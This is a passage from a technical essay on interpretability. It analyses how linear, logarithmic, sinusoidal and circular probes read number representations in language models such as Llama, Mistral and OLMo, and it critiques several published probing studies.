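With the logarithmic code, the residuals instead fan out as the value rises. If noise ε with a constant standard deviation is added to log(n + 1), a logarithmic readout returns (n + 1)e^ε − 1, which for small noise is about n + (n + 1)ε. The typical error is therefore proportional to n + 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical error is about 0.1 at 10 and 10 at 999, so rounding recovers 10 essentially every time but 999 only about 4% of the time. With a linear code and constant noise, the residuals would form a band of constant width.

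Residuals that fan out as the value grows are weaker evidence for a logarithmic code if the researcher trained the probe to predict the logarithm, as Zhu and colleagues and Yuchi and colleagues did. Such training penalises a 10% error equally at 50 and at 5 billion, so the residuals can fan out even if the code is not logarithmic.

If the readout is linear and the code logarithmic, the residuals follow a curve even without noise. For the integers from 0 to 999, the best linear readout of the logarithmic code is

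prediction = 499.5 + 256 × [log(n + 1) − 5.91]

The probe's residual is about 1,014 at a value of 0, reaches zero near 67, falls to −151 near 255, returns to zero near 641 and rises to 245 at the end of the range. These errors are large, but they depend only on the value, and a readout with the opposite bend removes them completely. This kind of curvature is therefore evidence of a fault in the probe. If the readout is too curved for the code, as when a linear probe is trained to predict the logarithm from a linear code, the residuals bend the other way.

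### Repeats and jumps

Digit codes and periodic codes can leave residuals that repeat every 10 or every 100. Suppose a probe on one-hot digits is correct except that its prediction rises by only half a unit for each step in the units digit. The residual then rises from −2.25 for numbers ending in 0 to 2.25 for numbers ending in 9, and starts again at the next multiple of ten. Other errors with a standard deviation of 30 would hide this pattern on an ordinary plot, but averaging the residuals by last digit can reveal it. With 1,000 numbers for each last digit, each average has a standard error of about 0.95, and the averages for 0 and 9 should differ by 4.5.

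A readout that decides each digit separately makes a different kind of error. A small amount of noise has no effect, and noise large enough to change a digit produces an error that is a multiple of that digit's place value (1, 10 or 100). Levy and Geva suggest that this robustness may be why models use digits. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 in a code for the whole value, but is too small to change a separately stored digit.

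They found errors like this in Llama 3 8B's answers. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, most of the model's errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the last. But these are errors in the model's output. A missed carry would also make an answer wrong by exactly 10 or 100, so the pattern could come from the calculation rather than from how the model stores the inputs.

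Their comparison task avoids this problem because it involves no carrying. Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It was right on 94% of pairs that differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. A model that compared two noisy magnitudes should make many more errors on pairs like 471 and 472 than on pairs like 172 and 972, so the result is evidence against that kind of comparison.

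Residuals can also jump where the number of digits changes. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) calculated the first principal component of the activations of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for the integers from 0 to 360. The component was nearly linear from 0 to 99 but broke sharply at 100. Levy and Geva found a similar division in Llama 3 8B, where 0 to 99 and 100 to 999 lie on separate half circles. Both models use one token for each of these numbers, so the division follows the number of digits, not the number of tokens.

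A break in a principal component does not always produce a jump in a probe's residuals. If all three-digit numbers share an extra vector, for example, the predictions stay smooth as long as the vector points in a direction that the probe can ignore while still predicting the value.

### A slope that looks like compression

One pattern appears even when the code is linear and the probe is the best possible. Write Z for the true value, P for the prediction and r = Z − P for the residual. Ordinary least squares makes r uncorrelated with P on the data used for fitting. Otherwise, stretching or shrinking the predictions would reduce the error. Since Z = P + r, it follows that

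Cov(r, Z) = Cov(r, P) + Var(r) = Var(r)

The slope of the residuals r against the true value Z is Var(r)/Var(Z), which equals 1 − R². The residuals therefore rise with the true value unless the fit is perfect.

If a linear code for 0 to 999 has enough noise to reduce R² to 0.75, the residuals (true minus predicted) have a slope of 0.25 against the true value. On average, the best linear probe returns 125 for 0 and 874 for 999. The probe moves its predictions towards the mean because the activations are noisy. This makes it look as if the network squeezes large numbers together, even though the code has no compression.

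At an R² of 0.9999 the slope is too small to matter, but many published probes are less accurate. The probe that Yuchi and colleagues fitted to Mistral-7B, using numbers from scientific papers, had an R² of 0.51, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the true logarithms. The square of 0.71 is 0.50, almost the same as R², as expected when a probe's residuals are uncorrelated with its predictions. The slope of the residuals against the true values is then about 0.49. For a number 16 times the typical size, or four units higher in base-2 logarithms, the average prediction is about two units too low, which corresponds to about a quarter of the true number. Someone who plotted these errors against the true values could easily conclude that the model underestimates large numbers.

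The same slope appears in the errors of models that estimate people's ages from brain scans. These models tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. *Longitudinal Analysis of Brain-Predicted Age* describes the bias as nearly universal across datasets and methods, and its causes as largely unknown. For least squares, the derivation above is enough to explain it.

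Many of these researchers remove the slope after fitting. *Mapping the brain-web morphology to characterise ageing and cognitive impairment*, for example, models the error as a straight line in the person's true age. Some corrections of this type add the true age back into the prediction, which makes any accuracy score calculated afterwards misleading. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* cites Butler and colleagues, who showed that the corrected predictions have a correlation of at least 0.87 with true age even if the scans contain no information about age. If a number probe always returns 499.5, this correction even turns every prediction into the true value.

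Plotting the residuals of the unadjusted predictions against both the predictions and the true values is safer. For the noisy linear code, the residuals slope against the true values but not against the predictions. The linear readout of the logarithmic code has almost the same R², 0.76, but its residuals are curved on both plots. If the residuals still slope against the predictions on held-out data, the problem is in the fit itself. A large penalty on the weights makes the residuals rise with the predictions, and overfitting usually makes them fall.

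The plot against the true values is still necessary because the sawtooth is visible only there. With bins 100 wide, every value from 400 to 499 has the same prediction, so on a plot against predictions the residuals for those values form a vertical line centred on zero.

### Zhu and colleagues: three layers of LLaMA-2-7B

Zhu and colleagues plotted their probes' predictions for the first number in each addition question at three layers of LLaMA-2-7B. At layer 0, the first layer after the embeddings, predictions for numbers of the same length form horizontal bands. At layer 10, the predictions are very close to the true values. At layer 30, the second-to-last layer, errors spread evenly around the true values. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first makes a rough estimate from the number's length and then refines it in later layers, and that some information may be lost in the process.

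The bands are the staircase pattern on a logarithmic scale, as expected from a probe that relies mainly on length and so returns about 4,750 for every four-digit number. They are weaker evidence that the model has estimated the number, because the probe's weights can turn a length into a magnitude, just as they supply the powers of ten in the readout for one-hot digits.

The predictions at layer 10 can look nearly perfect on a plot even though most of them miss by more than 1%. Numbers of 2 to 10 digits span about 30 units of base-2 logarithm, and an error of 20% is only 0.26 units, which is hard to see on a plot of the whole range.

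Refining an estimate is only one possible reason that the probe's error falls between layers 0 and 10. The network could also be collecting digits, which would lower the error of a probe for the logarithm in much the same way. With one token per digit, the activation at the last digit has to collect the earlier digits from their own positions. Levy and Geva found that their digit-by-digit probes were especially inaccurate in the first three layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which they attribute to the time it takes to combine numbers that span several tokens.

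The refinement and digit accounts differ in the order in which the digits should become readable. Under refinement, the leading digits should come first and the units last. But the token at the last position is the units digit, so its embedding identifies that digit exactly before the first layer. At that stage the position lacks the leading digits, which matter most for a rough estimate. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B, replacing the activation at the final digit changed the first number only in its units, which also fits the digit account. A better test would probe for each digit separately at every layer.

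The network may still contain the number in the late layers, despite the probe's errors there. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tested periodic probes on six models from three other families, using numbers up to 999 in ordinary sentences. Most of the scores below 80% came from the first or last layer. In the middle layers, a few features of the activations contain the numerical information, but in the first and last layers it is spread over many features that also serve ordinary language, which makes it harder to read. This is a plausible explanation for the errors at layer 30, but the result doesn't confirm it because the models and number lengths differ.

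These errors may not matter for the arithmetic. In Mistral-7B, replacing the activations at the digits before layer 14 changed the answer greatly, but replacing them after layer 20 had little effect. If LLaMA-2-7B works the same way, it has already used the digits by layer 30.

### Cacioli: distances between activations

A researcher can also look for a pattern without fitting a probe, by measuring the distances between the activations for different numbers. In a preprint, Cacioli put each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five sentences and averaged the five activations for each number. Cacioli compared the distances between all 325 pairs of averages with the differences between the numbers and with the differences between their logarithms.

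The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear scale in all 16 later layers of both main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. At the best layers of the Llama model, it accounted for 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, compared with 14 to 32% for the linear scale. Cacioli also tested whether the number of digits could explain the result, and found that log-magnitude explained 55 to 63% of the distance structure and digit count 8 to 15%. These are partial R² values, which measure what each factor explains after allowing for the other, so they are not shares of a single total.

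The comparison with digit count does not rule out a code for individual digits, because such a code gives 300 and 700 different activations even though they have the same digit count. A digit code can also favour the logarithmic scale when most of the numbers are round. With one-hot digits, 3 and 7 differ in one digit, 3 and 30 in two, and 300 and 700 in one. The differences between their logarithms (0.85, 2.3 and 0.85) are in the same order as these digit differences, but the differences between the numbers themselves (4, 27 and 400) are not.

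One-hot digits alone could not explain Cacioli's results, because they would put most of the 325 pairs at the same distance. The rank correlation between the Llama distances and the logarithmic scale was 0.93 to 0.96, so the activations probably contain something that varies gradually with size, though they could also contain digits.

The choice of numbers makes periodic structure especially hard to find. Every number above 15 in the set ends in 0, so all of them fall on the same point of a circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared every pair of integers from 0 to 360 in GPT-J and found a clear periodic pattern in the distances. Cacioli planned to test for periodic residuals only if the logarithmic and related models fitted badly. They fitted well, so the test was not run. But a good overall fit does not rule out a small periodic component, which could still identify the last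 digit.

Zhu and colleagues trained their linear probes to predict the logarithm of each value, which a linear probe should be able to recover from a logarithmic code. The probes' success therefore doesn't conflict with logarithmic geometry. Cacioli offers the results as a way to reconcile the two, on the grounds that the logarithmic curve is smooth enough to be nearly straight over short stretches, so linear probes can still recover values. But local straightness would not have been enough for probes trained on the values themselves, as the residuals of up to 1,014 in the idealised code show.

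More generally, distances and linear probes can give different results because a distance combines differences in every direction, while a linear probe can pick out one direction and ignore the rest. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) interprets several popular measures of similarity between sets of activations as averages over many possible targets for a linear readout. We can learn little from such an average about how precisely a linear readout can recover one particular target, such as the value of a number.

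Distances between activations can closely follow a logarithmic scale whether or not the code stores every integer exactly, as two artificial codes show. The first adds one-hot digits, scaled down a hundredfold, to the logarithmic code. The second rounds log(n + 1) to the nearest 0.1. For Cacioli's 26 numbers, both codes produce distances that closely follow the logarithmic scale and give each number a distinct activation. Without noise, a linear readout recovers every integer exactly from the first code, but the second gives 472 and 473 the same activation.

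Averaging over sentences also hides some of the error. Bassi and Tomar (2026) point out in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* that averages can form an orderly arrangement even when individual activations lie far from it. In their study of three models, they grouped numbers from web text by order of magnitude and found no clear ordering among the group averages, but linear probes could still partly read the order of magnitude, with a held-out R² between 0.54 and 0.69.

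Distances between single activations for neighbouring numbers would be better evidence about exactness. If the activation for 472 in one sentence were always closer to those for 472 in other sentences than to any for 471 or 473, and the same held for every other pair of values, a readout could recover the number by finding the nearest stored example. A number that failed this test might still be recoverable, because a probe might be able to ignore the directions in which the sentences differ. Cacioli's set contains consecutive integers only up to 10, so it cannot be used to test larger numbers this way.

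## Errors caused by the wrong form of readout

Suppose a network places the integers from 0 to 999 evenly around one circle, so that the activation for n is the point at an angle of 0.36° × n. This code stores every value exactly, because dividing the angle by 0.36° recovers n without error. Yet the best linear probe for this code has an R² of 0.61 and an RMSE of 181, and all of that error comes from the probe.

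### One circle and a weighted sum

If a network stores a value from 0 to 999 as an angle θ on a circle, with activation coordinates cos θ and sin θ, a linear probe can only return a·cos θ + b·sin θ + c. This output traces one sine wave as θ goes round the circle. The true value follows a sawtooth, rising steadily from 0 to 999 and dropping back to 0 where the circle closes. The probe's best R² is therefore the share of the sawtooth's variance that one such wave can explain.

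A Fourier series, which writes a repeating shape as a sum of waves, gives the answer. Let x = n/1000 be the fraction of the circle covered. For x between 0 and 1,

x = 1/2 − (1/π) × [sin 2πx + (1/2) sin 4πx + (1/3) sin 6πx + …]

A wave of height A has a variance of A²/2, so the first wave, with height 1/π, has a variance of 1/(2π²). The variance of x itself is 1/12. Over a full circle, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so no choice of a, b and c lets the probe pick up any of the later terms. Its best R² is

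(1/(2π²)) ÷ (1/12) = 6/π² ≈ 0.608

This treats the value as continuous, but for 1,000 separate integers the result changes only in the sixth decimal place.

The best linear prediction is close to 500 − 318 sin θ. It is about 500 for both 0 and 999, which are neighbours on the circle, and about 312 for both 100 and 400. Applying a nonlinear function to the predictions was enough to correct a linear probe on the logarithmic code, but here no such function can separate 100 from 400, because the probe gives both the same output. The researcher has to apply a different readout to the activation itself.

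Adding circles with periods of 100 and 10 makes the code much more robust, since neighbouring integers are 36° apart on the period-10 circle. But the best linear R² rises only from 0.608 to 0.614, because the new circles add only the 10th and 100th waves in the series, and the k-th wave accounts for 1/k² as much variance as the first. The circles that contribute most to exactness therefore barely raise a linear probe's score.

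Some researchers deliberately build such a code into a model. *FoNE* (2025) describes number embeddings in which one pair of coordinates represents the value modulo 10 (the remainder after division by 10), the next pair the value modulo 100, and so on. To read a number from the model's last layer, the method finds, for each pair, the digit whose point on the circle is closest. Someone probing an ordinary language model has to guess which readout to use, because they did not design its code.

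### Kadlčík and colleagues: four probes for the same embeddings

One way to test such guesses is to fit several readout forms to the same activations. Kadlčík and colleagues did this with the token embeddings of 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four probes return a number directly from the embedding x:

- linear: a·x + b
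- logarithmic: exp(a·x + b) − 1

Here a is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The researchers fitted both by least squares and rounded the output to the nearest integer. The other two probes give every integer i a score and return the integer with the highest one:

- sinusoidal: (W_out s_i) · (W_in x)
- binary: (W_out b_i) · (W_in x)

The matrix W_in reduces the embedding to 100 coordinates. The vector b_i lists the binary digits of i (0111011000 for 472), and s_i lists the values at i of a fixed set of sine and cosine waves. W_out maps either vector to another 100 coordinates, and the score is high if these match the coordinates from the embedding.

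The printed formula for the waves is probably wrong. It gives entry j of s_i as sin(i·e^j·1000/d) for even j, where d is a dimension of the probe, with a matching cosine for odd j. By the twentieth entry, the wave would oscillate millions of times between one integer and the next. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, a follow-up by largely the same group, repeats the formula almost unchanged. The formula resembles the position encoding of the original transformer, in which the frequencies fall from entry to entry, so it may be missing a minus sign and a logarithm. The exact set of waves is therefore uncertain.

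Each fold of the cross-validation held out 50 integers. An ordinary classifier would fail this test completely, because it has separate weights for each possible answer and would have learned none for a held-out integer. The sinusoidal probe can compute what to expect for 472 from s_472, using the W_out it learned from other integers. During training it chose only among the training integers, but in the test it chose among all 1,000.

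The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect for almost every model and consistently beat the other three. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it misread only four integers (0, 4, 977 and 999), for an accuracy of 99.6%. Since 0 and 999 are the ends of the range, the probe had training examples on only one side of them.

All four probes read the same embeddings, so the differences in their accuracy can't come from what the embeddings contain. The linear and logarithmic probes themselves caused the errors they made on integers that the sinusoidal probe read correctly.

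OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did badly on them. The model still made errors on only 0.05% of additions, compared with 0.21% for OLMo 2 13B, whose embeddings are more regular, so the probe's failure is a poor measure of the representation. The model receives each number only through its embedding, so the embeddings must at least distinguish the numbers. They may follow a rule that none of the four probes can express, or they may be closer to a lookup table that later layers have learned to use. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires prior knowledge of how the numbers are encoded and does not apply to this model.

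### Misread numbers and arithmetic errors

If a model relies on the sinusoidal pattern, it should make more mistakes with numbers that deviate from it. Kadlčík and colleagues counted how many of each model's arithmetic errors involved a number that the probe had misread. The share ranged from 0% for subtraction in Llama 3 8B to 41% for addition in OLMo 2 13B. They conclude that the quality of the embeddings affects arithmetic.

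These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often the misread numbers appear in the questions. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model misread four integers, but only one of them, 4, could appear in the addition questions, which used numbers from 1 to 499. It appears in 0.4% of the possible pairs, yet 4.6% of the errors involved it. In subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 could all appear. They occur in 0.6% of the pairs and accounted for 0.39% of the errors. Questions containing a misread number were therefore much more error-prone than average in addition, but no more error-prone than average in subtraction.

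The researchers then tried to repair the four embeddings. They froze the sinusoidal probe and adjusted the embeddings by gradient descent to fit the pattern better. In additions where one of the four numbers was an input or the correct answer, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. In multiplications it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is better evidence than the error counts that the model uses the pattern, because only the embeddings changed. But about three quarters of the addition errors remained, and the researchers acknowledge that four tokens in one model are a very small sample. A comparison with equally large changes in other directions would show whether the improvement depends on the sinusoidal pattern.

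### Why a flexible probe can miss a periodic code

Kadlčík and colleagues say their results contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that language models encode numbers linearly. Zhu and colleagues supported that finding partly by showing that multilayer probes with 256 intermediate units generally did no better than linear ones. They reasoned that if the encoding were strongly non-linear, the multilayer probes should have done better because they can fit non-linear functions.

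With enough intermediate units, a multilayer probe can in principle approximate the angle of a point on a circle as closely as one likes. But training might not find that function, for at least two reasons.

One reason is that the finer digits barely affect the squared error, as with the long decimals. For the integers from 0 to 999, the units digit contributes only 0.01% of the variance, so a probe that reads the hundreds and tens would reduce its squared error very little by learning to read the units too. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on base-2 logarithms of numbers with up to ten digits, which makes the units digit's contribution far smaller. Adding 1 to 4,700,000,000 changes its logarithm by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

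Another source of error is the break in the circle, where 999 meets 0. Their points are as close together as any other neighbours, but the output has to change by 999 between them instead of by 1. Gradient descent usually finds gradual functions first, and a penalty on large weights makes steep ones even harder to reach.

Suppose an activation contains the approximate magnitude of a number along one direction and its exact digits on several circles. A linear probe would read the magnitude. A multilayer probe could read it just as well, and using the circles might then reduce its error so little that it never learned to do so. The two probes would have nearly the same error even though the activation determined the number exactly. Equal scores therefore show that the approximate magnitude can be read linearly, but they are weak evidence about whether the activation also contains finer information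 in another form.

The two studies are also less directly opposed than they appear, because they differ in nearly every part of the experiment.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Kadlčík and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | All layers, at the number's last digit | Token embeddings |
| Numbers | 2 to 10 digits, one token per digit | 0 to 999, one token per number |
| Target | Base-2 logarithm | The integer itself |
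| Correct if | Within 1% | Exactly right |
| Test data | New questions, which may repeat short numbers | Integers missing from training |

The token 472 has one embedding for the whole number, whereas the activation at the last digit of a ten-digit number may lack information about some of the earlier digits. Near-perfect readout of embeddings therefore doesn't show that Zhu and colleagues' probes caused the errors they found in later layers.

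*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* compares sinusoidal probes with the earlier linear, logarithmic and binary ones on activations from every layer, for numbers in ordinary sentences. Both sinusoidal probes were more than 80% accurate in all but two cases and more than 90% accurate in most, and they again did better than the others. The wrong form of readout can therefore cause errors in later layers too. But these numbers also had one token each, so the comparison doesn't cover the longer numbers that Zhu and colleagues used.

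### Levy and Geva: a circle for each digit

Levy and Geva's experiment is closer to the earlier one, because one of their two models, Mistral 7B, is also one that Zhu and colleagues probed. They gave each model the numbers up to 2,000 one at a time, fitted their probes to the last-token activations for 1,800 of these numbers, and tested the probes on the other 200.

For each decimal digit, they fitted a matrix P with two rows. If h is the activation and k is the digit, P minimises the average of

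‖P h − (cos(2πk/10), sin(2πk/10))‖²

A circular probe is a linear regression with two targets, the cosine and sine of the digit's angle on a circle. The only non-linear step is a fixed formula that converts the predicted point into a digit, so the probe doesn't have to learn the break between 9 and 0, as a multilayer probe would. Each digit position has its own targets, so an error in the units digit counts as much as an error in the hundreds digit.

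Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 92% of the held-out numbers in Mistral 7B and 91% in Llama 3 8B. Fewer than half of Zhu and colleagues' predictions for Mistral were within 1% of the correct value. Zhu and colleagues used longer numbers and put them inside addition questions, so the readout doesn't explain all of the difference. But for short numbers at least, a single activation in Mistral usually contains every digit in a form that a suitable probe can read.

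Levy and Geva also tried other bases. Base 5 came second, with 67% in Llama and 72% in Mistral, and no other base exceeded 16%. They treat these low scores as a baseline for the result in base 10.

The low scores are still far above random guessing, which would be right about once in 2,000 attempts. For Llama, the probes scored 8% in base 11 and 6% in base 13. A probe that read the leading digits correctly and guessed the last would score about 9% and 8%. This suggests that the activations contain the number's approximate magnitude, which is enough to determine the leading digits in any base, but little information about remainders unrelated to decimal notation.

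When they put the whole value on a single circle with 2,000 positions, the accuracy was below 1%. They conclude that a direct circular representation of the value is not accurate enough for arithmetic. But this test was much harder than reading a digit from a ten-position circle. The 2,000 positions are 0.18° apart, so the predicted angle has to be within 0.09° of the right one. A ten-position circle allows an error of up to 18°, 200 times as large. The activations could therefore contain a circle for the whole value accurate to a degree or two, and the probe would still get nearly every number wrong. Linear probes for the separate digits gave a similar pattern across bases but were less accurate than the circular ones.

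How well a linear probe can read a digit depends on which waves the activations contain. If they contain only the wave with period 10, which places the digits on a circle, the best linear readout has an R² of 0.63. Adding the waves with periods 5 and 2 raises it to 0.84. Adding the remaining two, with periods 3⅓ and 2½, makes the readout exact, because any function of a digit is a weighted sum of these five waves and a constant. The code with one-hot digits contains all five, so a linear probe could read it perfectly.

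To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles, Levy and Geva had it add zero to a number, and at layer 3 they reversed the part of the activation that lay in one digit's plane. This moves the digit halfway round its circle, so changing the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In about half of the cases the answer was close, for example with the changed digit off by one. An intervention based on a linear code for the whole value produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time, and replacing the number with a random one would do so 0.1% of the time.

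The model therefore makes some use of these planes, but they can't be the only place where it keeps the digits. Levy and Geva suggest that there may be other representations, or that some information moves on before layer 3. The near misses may arise because adding 5 to a digit always switches it between odd and even. If the activation also contains a wave of period 2, which the intervention leaves unchanged, the circle indicates a 2 while that wave still indicates an odd digit. The model might then answer 1 or 3, the odd digits closest to 2.

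### Peaks in the spectrum

Researchers can look for periodic structure without fitting a probe. They treat each coordinate of the embeddings as a sequence over the numbers 0 to 999 and use a Fourier transform to measure how strongly it oscillates at each period. They then add the results across coordinates to get the spectrum. A peak at period 10 means that the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit share a component. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that the 63 strongest frequencies are the same in every model it compared, which is not true of randomly chosen words.

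*Convergent Evolution* shows that a peak at period 10 doesn't guarantee that the last digit can be read from the embeddings. If the numbers are grouped by last digit and the embeddings in each group are averaged, the power at period 10 and its harmonics (5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2) is proportional to the variance of the ten averages. When this power is zero, the averages are identical and a linear probe has nothing to use. When it is large, the averages differ, but individual embeddings may be scattered so widely around them that the groups overlap.

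A code can have a strong period-10 component in its spectrum even when a probe can barely read the last digit from it. Suppose a one-dimensional code represents each of a thousand numbers n as sin(2πn/10) plus an arbitrary offset, drawn separately for each number from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 3. The spectrum has nearly 30 times as much power at period 10 as at neighbouring periods, because the wave adds up over the thousand numbers while the offsets largely cancel. But a probe reads one number at a time, and the offset for a single number is usually larger than the wave. Even the best possible classifier would find the last digit of a number whose offset it has not seen only about 12% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

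The proof in *Convergent Evolution* uses a different code, in which nothing is random. With the notation n mod 10 for the last digit and ⌊n/10⌋ for the rest of the number, it is

e(n) = A·(n mod 10) + B·⌊n/10⌋

If B is more than nine times A, the numbers lie along a line in their usual order, so their last digits cycle from 0 to 9. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals, one for each class. With 1,000 numbers, it can therefore classify at most 10.9% of the last digits correctly, no matter how much power A produces at period 10.

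When B is exactly 10A, this code becomes e(n) = A·n, which is the linear code. Dividing by A gives n and therefore its last digit, so the linear classifier fails only because of its form. The linear code also shows a limit of the proof, because its power falls smoothly through period 10 without peaking there. The proof shows that high power is not enough for linear decoding, but the evidence against relying on visible peaks comes more from the experiments.

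In those experiments, the researchers trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They included a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but linear probes recovered the last digit from the transformer's embeddings about 87% of the time and did no better than chance on the LSTM's. The peaks in power also appeared when the researchers represented each number only by how often it occurs in the training text. They remained when the researchers replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to the original frequencies. This removed any connection between a number and its context, and probes again performed at chance.

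Shared peaks across models may therefore reflect little more than how often numbers appear in text. The agreement on 63 frequencies is evidence that the models' embeddings are similar, but only the decoding results show that the embeddings contain the values.

The readout also caused some of the transformer's probe error. The probes scored about 87% on the remainder after division by 10, but only about 71% on the remainder after division by 5. The first remainder determines the second, so converting the answers of the probe for division by 10 would give a score of at least about 87% on division by 5. The gap between the two scores therefore comes from the probe rather than the embeddings.

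The shape of the code may explain why a linear classifier has trouble with remainders on division by 5. On a circle of period 10, numbers ending in 2 and 7 are at opposite points, but they leave the same remainder, so the classifier has to put them in the same class. If a linear classifier assigns two points to the same class, it also assigns every point between them to that class. The lines joining the five pairs of opposite points all cross at the centre of the circle, which would therefore have to belong to all five classes, so a linear classifier can't separate the classes using this circle alone. It needs a separate wave of period 5, on which numbers ending in 2 and 7 coincide, and that wave may be too weak in these embeddings.

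### Whether a tailored probe supplies the structure

If a researcher builds waves or decimal digits into a sinusoidal or circular probe and then finds them in the network, the structure may have come from the probe. To judge whether it did, we need to separate what the researcher fixed in advance from what the data determined.

| Probe | Fixed in advance | Fitted to activations |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal, Kadlčík and colleagues | The range 0 to 999 and the set of waves | Which directions to read and how to combine the waves |
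| Binary, Kadlčík and colleagues | The range and the binary digits | Which directions to read and how to combine the digits |
| Sinusoidal, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* | The range and one wave per coordinate | Which directions to read, and each wave's frequency, phase and height |
| Circular, Levy and Geva | Base 10, the order of digits on the circle and their place values | Two directions for each digit |

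The objection is partly right. In every case the researcher supplied the meaning of the output, as with the linear readout of one-hot digits. The fit to the training data also shows very little, because W_in alone has far more weights than there are training integers (950).

The held-out integers are a real test because the fixed part of the probe can't get them right on its own. When 472 is missing from the probe's training data, the formula for the waves still predicts where its embedding should lie when mapped through W_in. The probe had no influence on where the network's training put that embedding. If the embeddings had nothing to do with the values, the prediction would be right about once in a thousand attempts, and checks with random vectors and shuffled embeddings gave zero accuracy. The probe can also fail on a real model, as it did on OLMo 2 32B.

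The binary probe helps separate the effect of the waves from that of the general design. It has the same two matrices and scoring rule but uses binary digits instead of waves, and it was consistently less accurate. The comparison isn't completely fair, because ten binary digits give W_out far fewer features than a large set of waves does.

Success on held-out integers does not show that the network's own code consists of sine waves. The first sinusoidal probe can combine its waves freely, and given enough periods it could also read one-hot digits, since each of those coordinates is a repeating function of n and therefore a sum of waves. It might even read a code that merely changed gradually with the value, because 471 and 473 are usually in the training data when 472 is not. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* raises a similar concern, that the first probe does not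 enforce a strict sinusoidal structure. Its newer probe allows only one wave for each of 100 coordinates:

score(i) = Σ_j A_j · sin(φ_j + f_j·i) · (W_in x)_j

Each wave has a fitted height A_j, phase φ_j and frequency f_j. The waves for all 1,000 integers depend on only 300 fitted parameters, so the probe can't store a separate pattern for each integer. It still read held-out numbers about as well as the first probe did.

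In the same paper, the researchers also fitted the newer probe to all but one of a model's layers and tested it on the remaining layer, using numbers that were also missing from the training data. For layers in the middle of the network, accuracy was close to 100%. A probe that had merely adapted its many weights to the peculiarities of one set of activations would be unlikely to do this. Levy and Geva report some evidence that their digit probes, which they fitted only to numerals, also work on numbers written as words.

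## Errors caused by limited data, regularisation and noise

A probe of the right form can still give wrong values for a quantity that the activations encode exactly. There may be too few examples to determine its weights, a regularisation penalty may keep the weights too small, or gradient descent may fail to find the right ones. Even the best possible probe will make errors if the activation for a number varies enough between sentences, and only these errors reflect a limit of the representation.

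### More coordinates than examples

Cacioli's linear probe had 4,096 weights and a constant, so fitting it to 26 numbers meant satisfying 26 equations with 4,097 unknowns. Unless the 26 activations are affinely dependent, infinitely many probes fit the numbers perfectly. A probe could be fitted just as well to any other 26 targets, including the same numbers in random order. The R² of 1 at every layer was therefore guaranteed. Cacioli then used the probe's weights as the direction of magnitude in an intervention, while acknowledging that the data do not determine that direction uniquely.

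When a linear probe has fewer training examples than coordinates, many sets of weights can fit the data perfectly, and software usually chooses the one with the smallest weights. Suppose the activations vary equally in all d directions, and some weighted sum of their coordinates gives the value exactly. With n examples, fewer than d, the smallest perfect fit captures only the part of the correct weights that lies in the space spanned by the training activations. On average, this part accounts for n/d of the correct weights' squared length, so the R² on new examples is about n/d. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, the R² is about 0.24, even though the activations encode the value exactly and the probe has the right form. The error drops to zero once there are slightly more than 4,096 examples.

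Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a probe may need fewer examples than this. The probe for the code with one-hot digits needed only 28 examples, because the code's thousand activations vary in only 27 directions.

The training examples also have to vary in the same ways as the test examples. Yuchi and colleagues fitted a probe to numbers in ordinary notation and tested it on numbers in scientific notation, where its R² was only 0.56. In the other direction, R² was 0.34. Yet a probe fitted to both notations had an R² above 0.998 on a mixture of the two. The best layer may have differed between these probes, but one set of weights can decode numbers in both notations. Much of the first two probes' error came from fitting them to a single notation, which did not penalise sensitivity to the differences between notations.

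### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a probe's held-out error against the number of training examples. If the error is still falling at the largest training set, some of it is due to lack of data. If it levels off above zero, the remaining error has another cause, such as the form of the probe or the activations. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) defines each point on the curve as an average over many random training sets of the same size, so that one lucky sample does not distort the curve.

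For ordinary least squares, which is linear regression without a penalty, the shape of the curve is known if the activations are roughly Gaussian. Let σ² be the average squared error of the best linear readout. With d coordinates and n examples, where n is larger than d + 1, the expected squared errors of the fitted probe are

training: σ² × (n − d)/n

held-out: σ² × (n − 1)/(n − d − 1)

As the number of training examples n grows, the training error rises towards the error floor σ² and the held-out error falls towards it. A researcher can therefore use the two errors to estimate σ² before either one reaches it.

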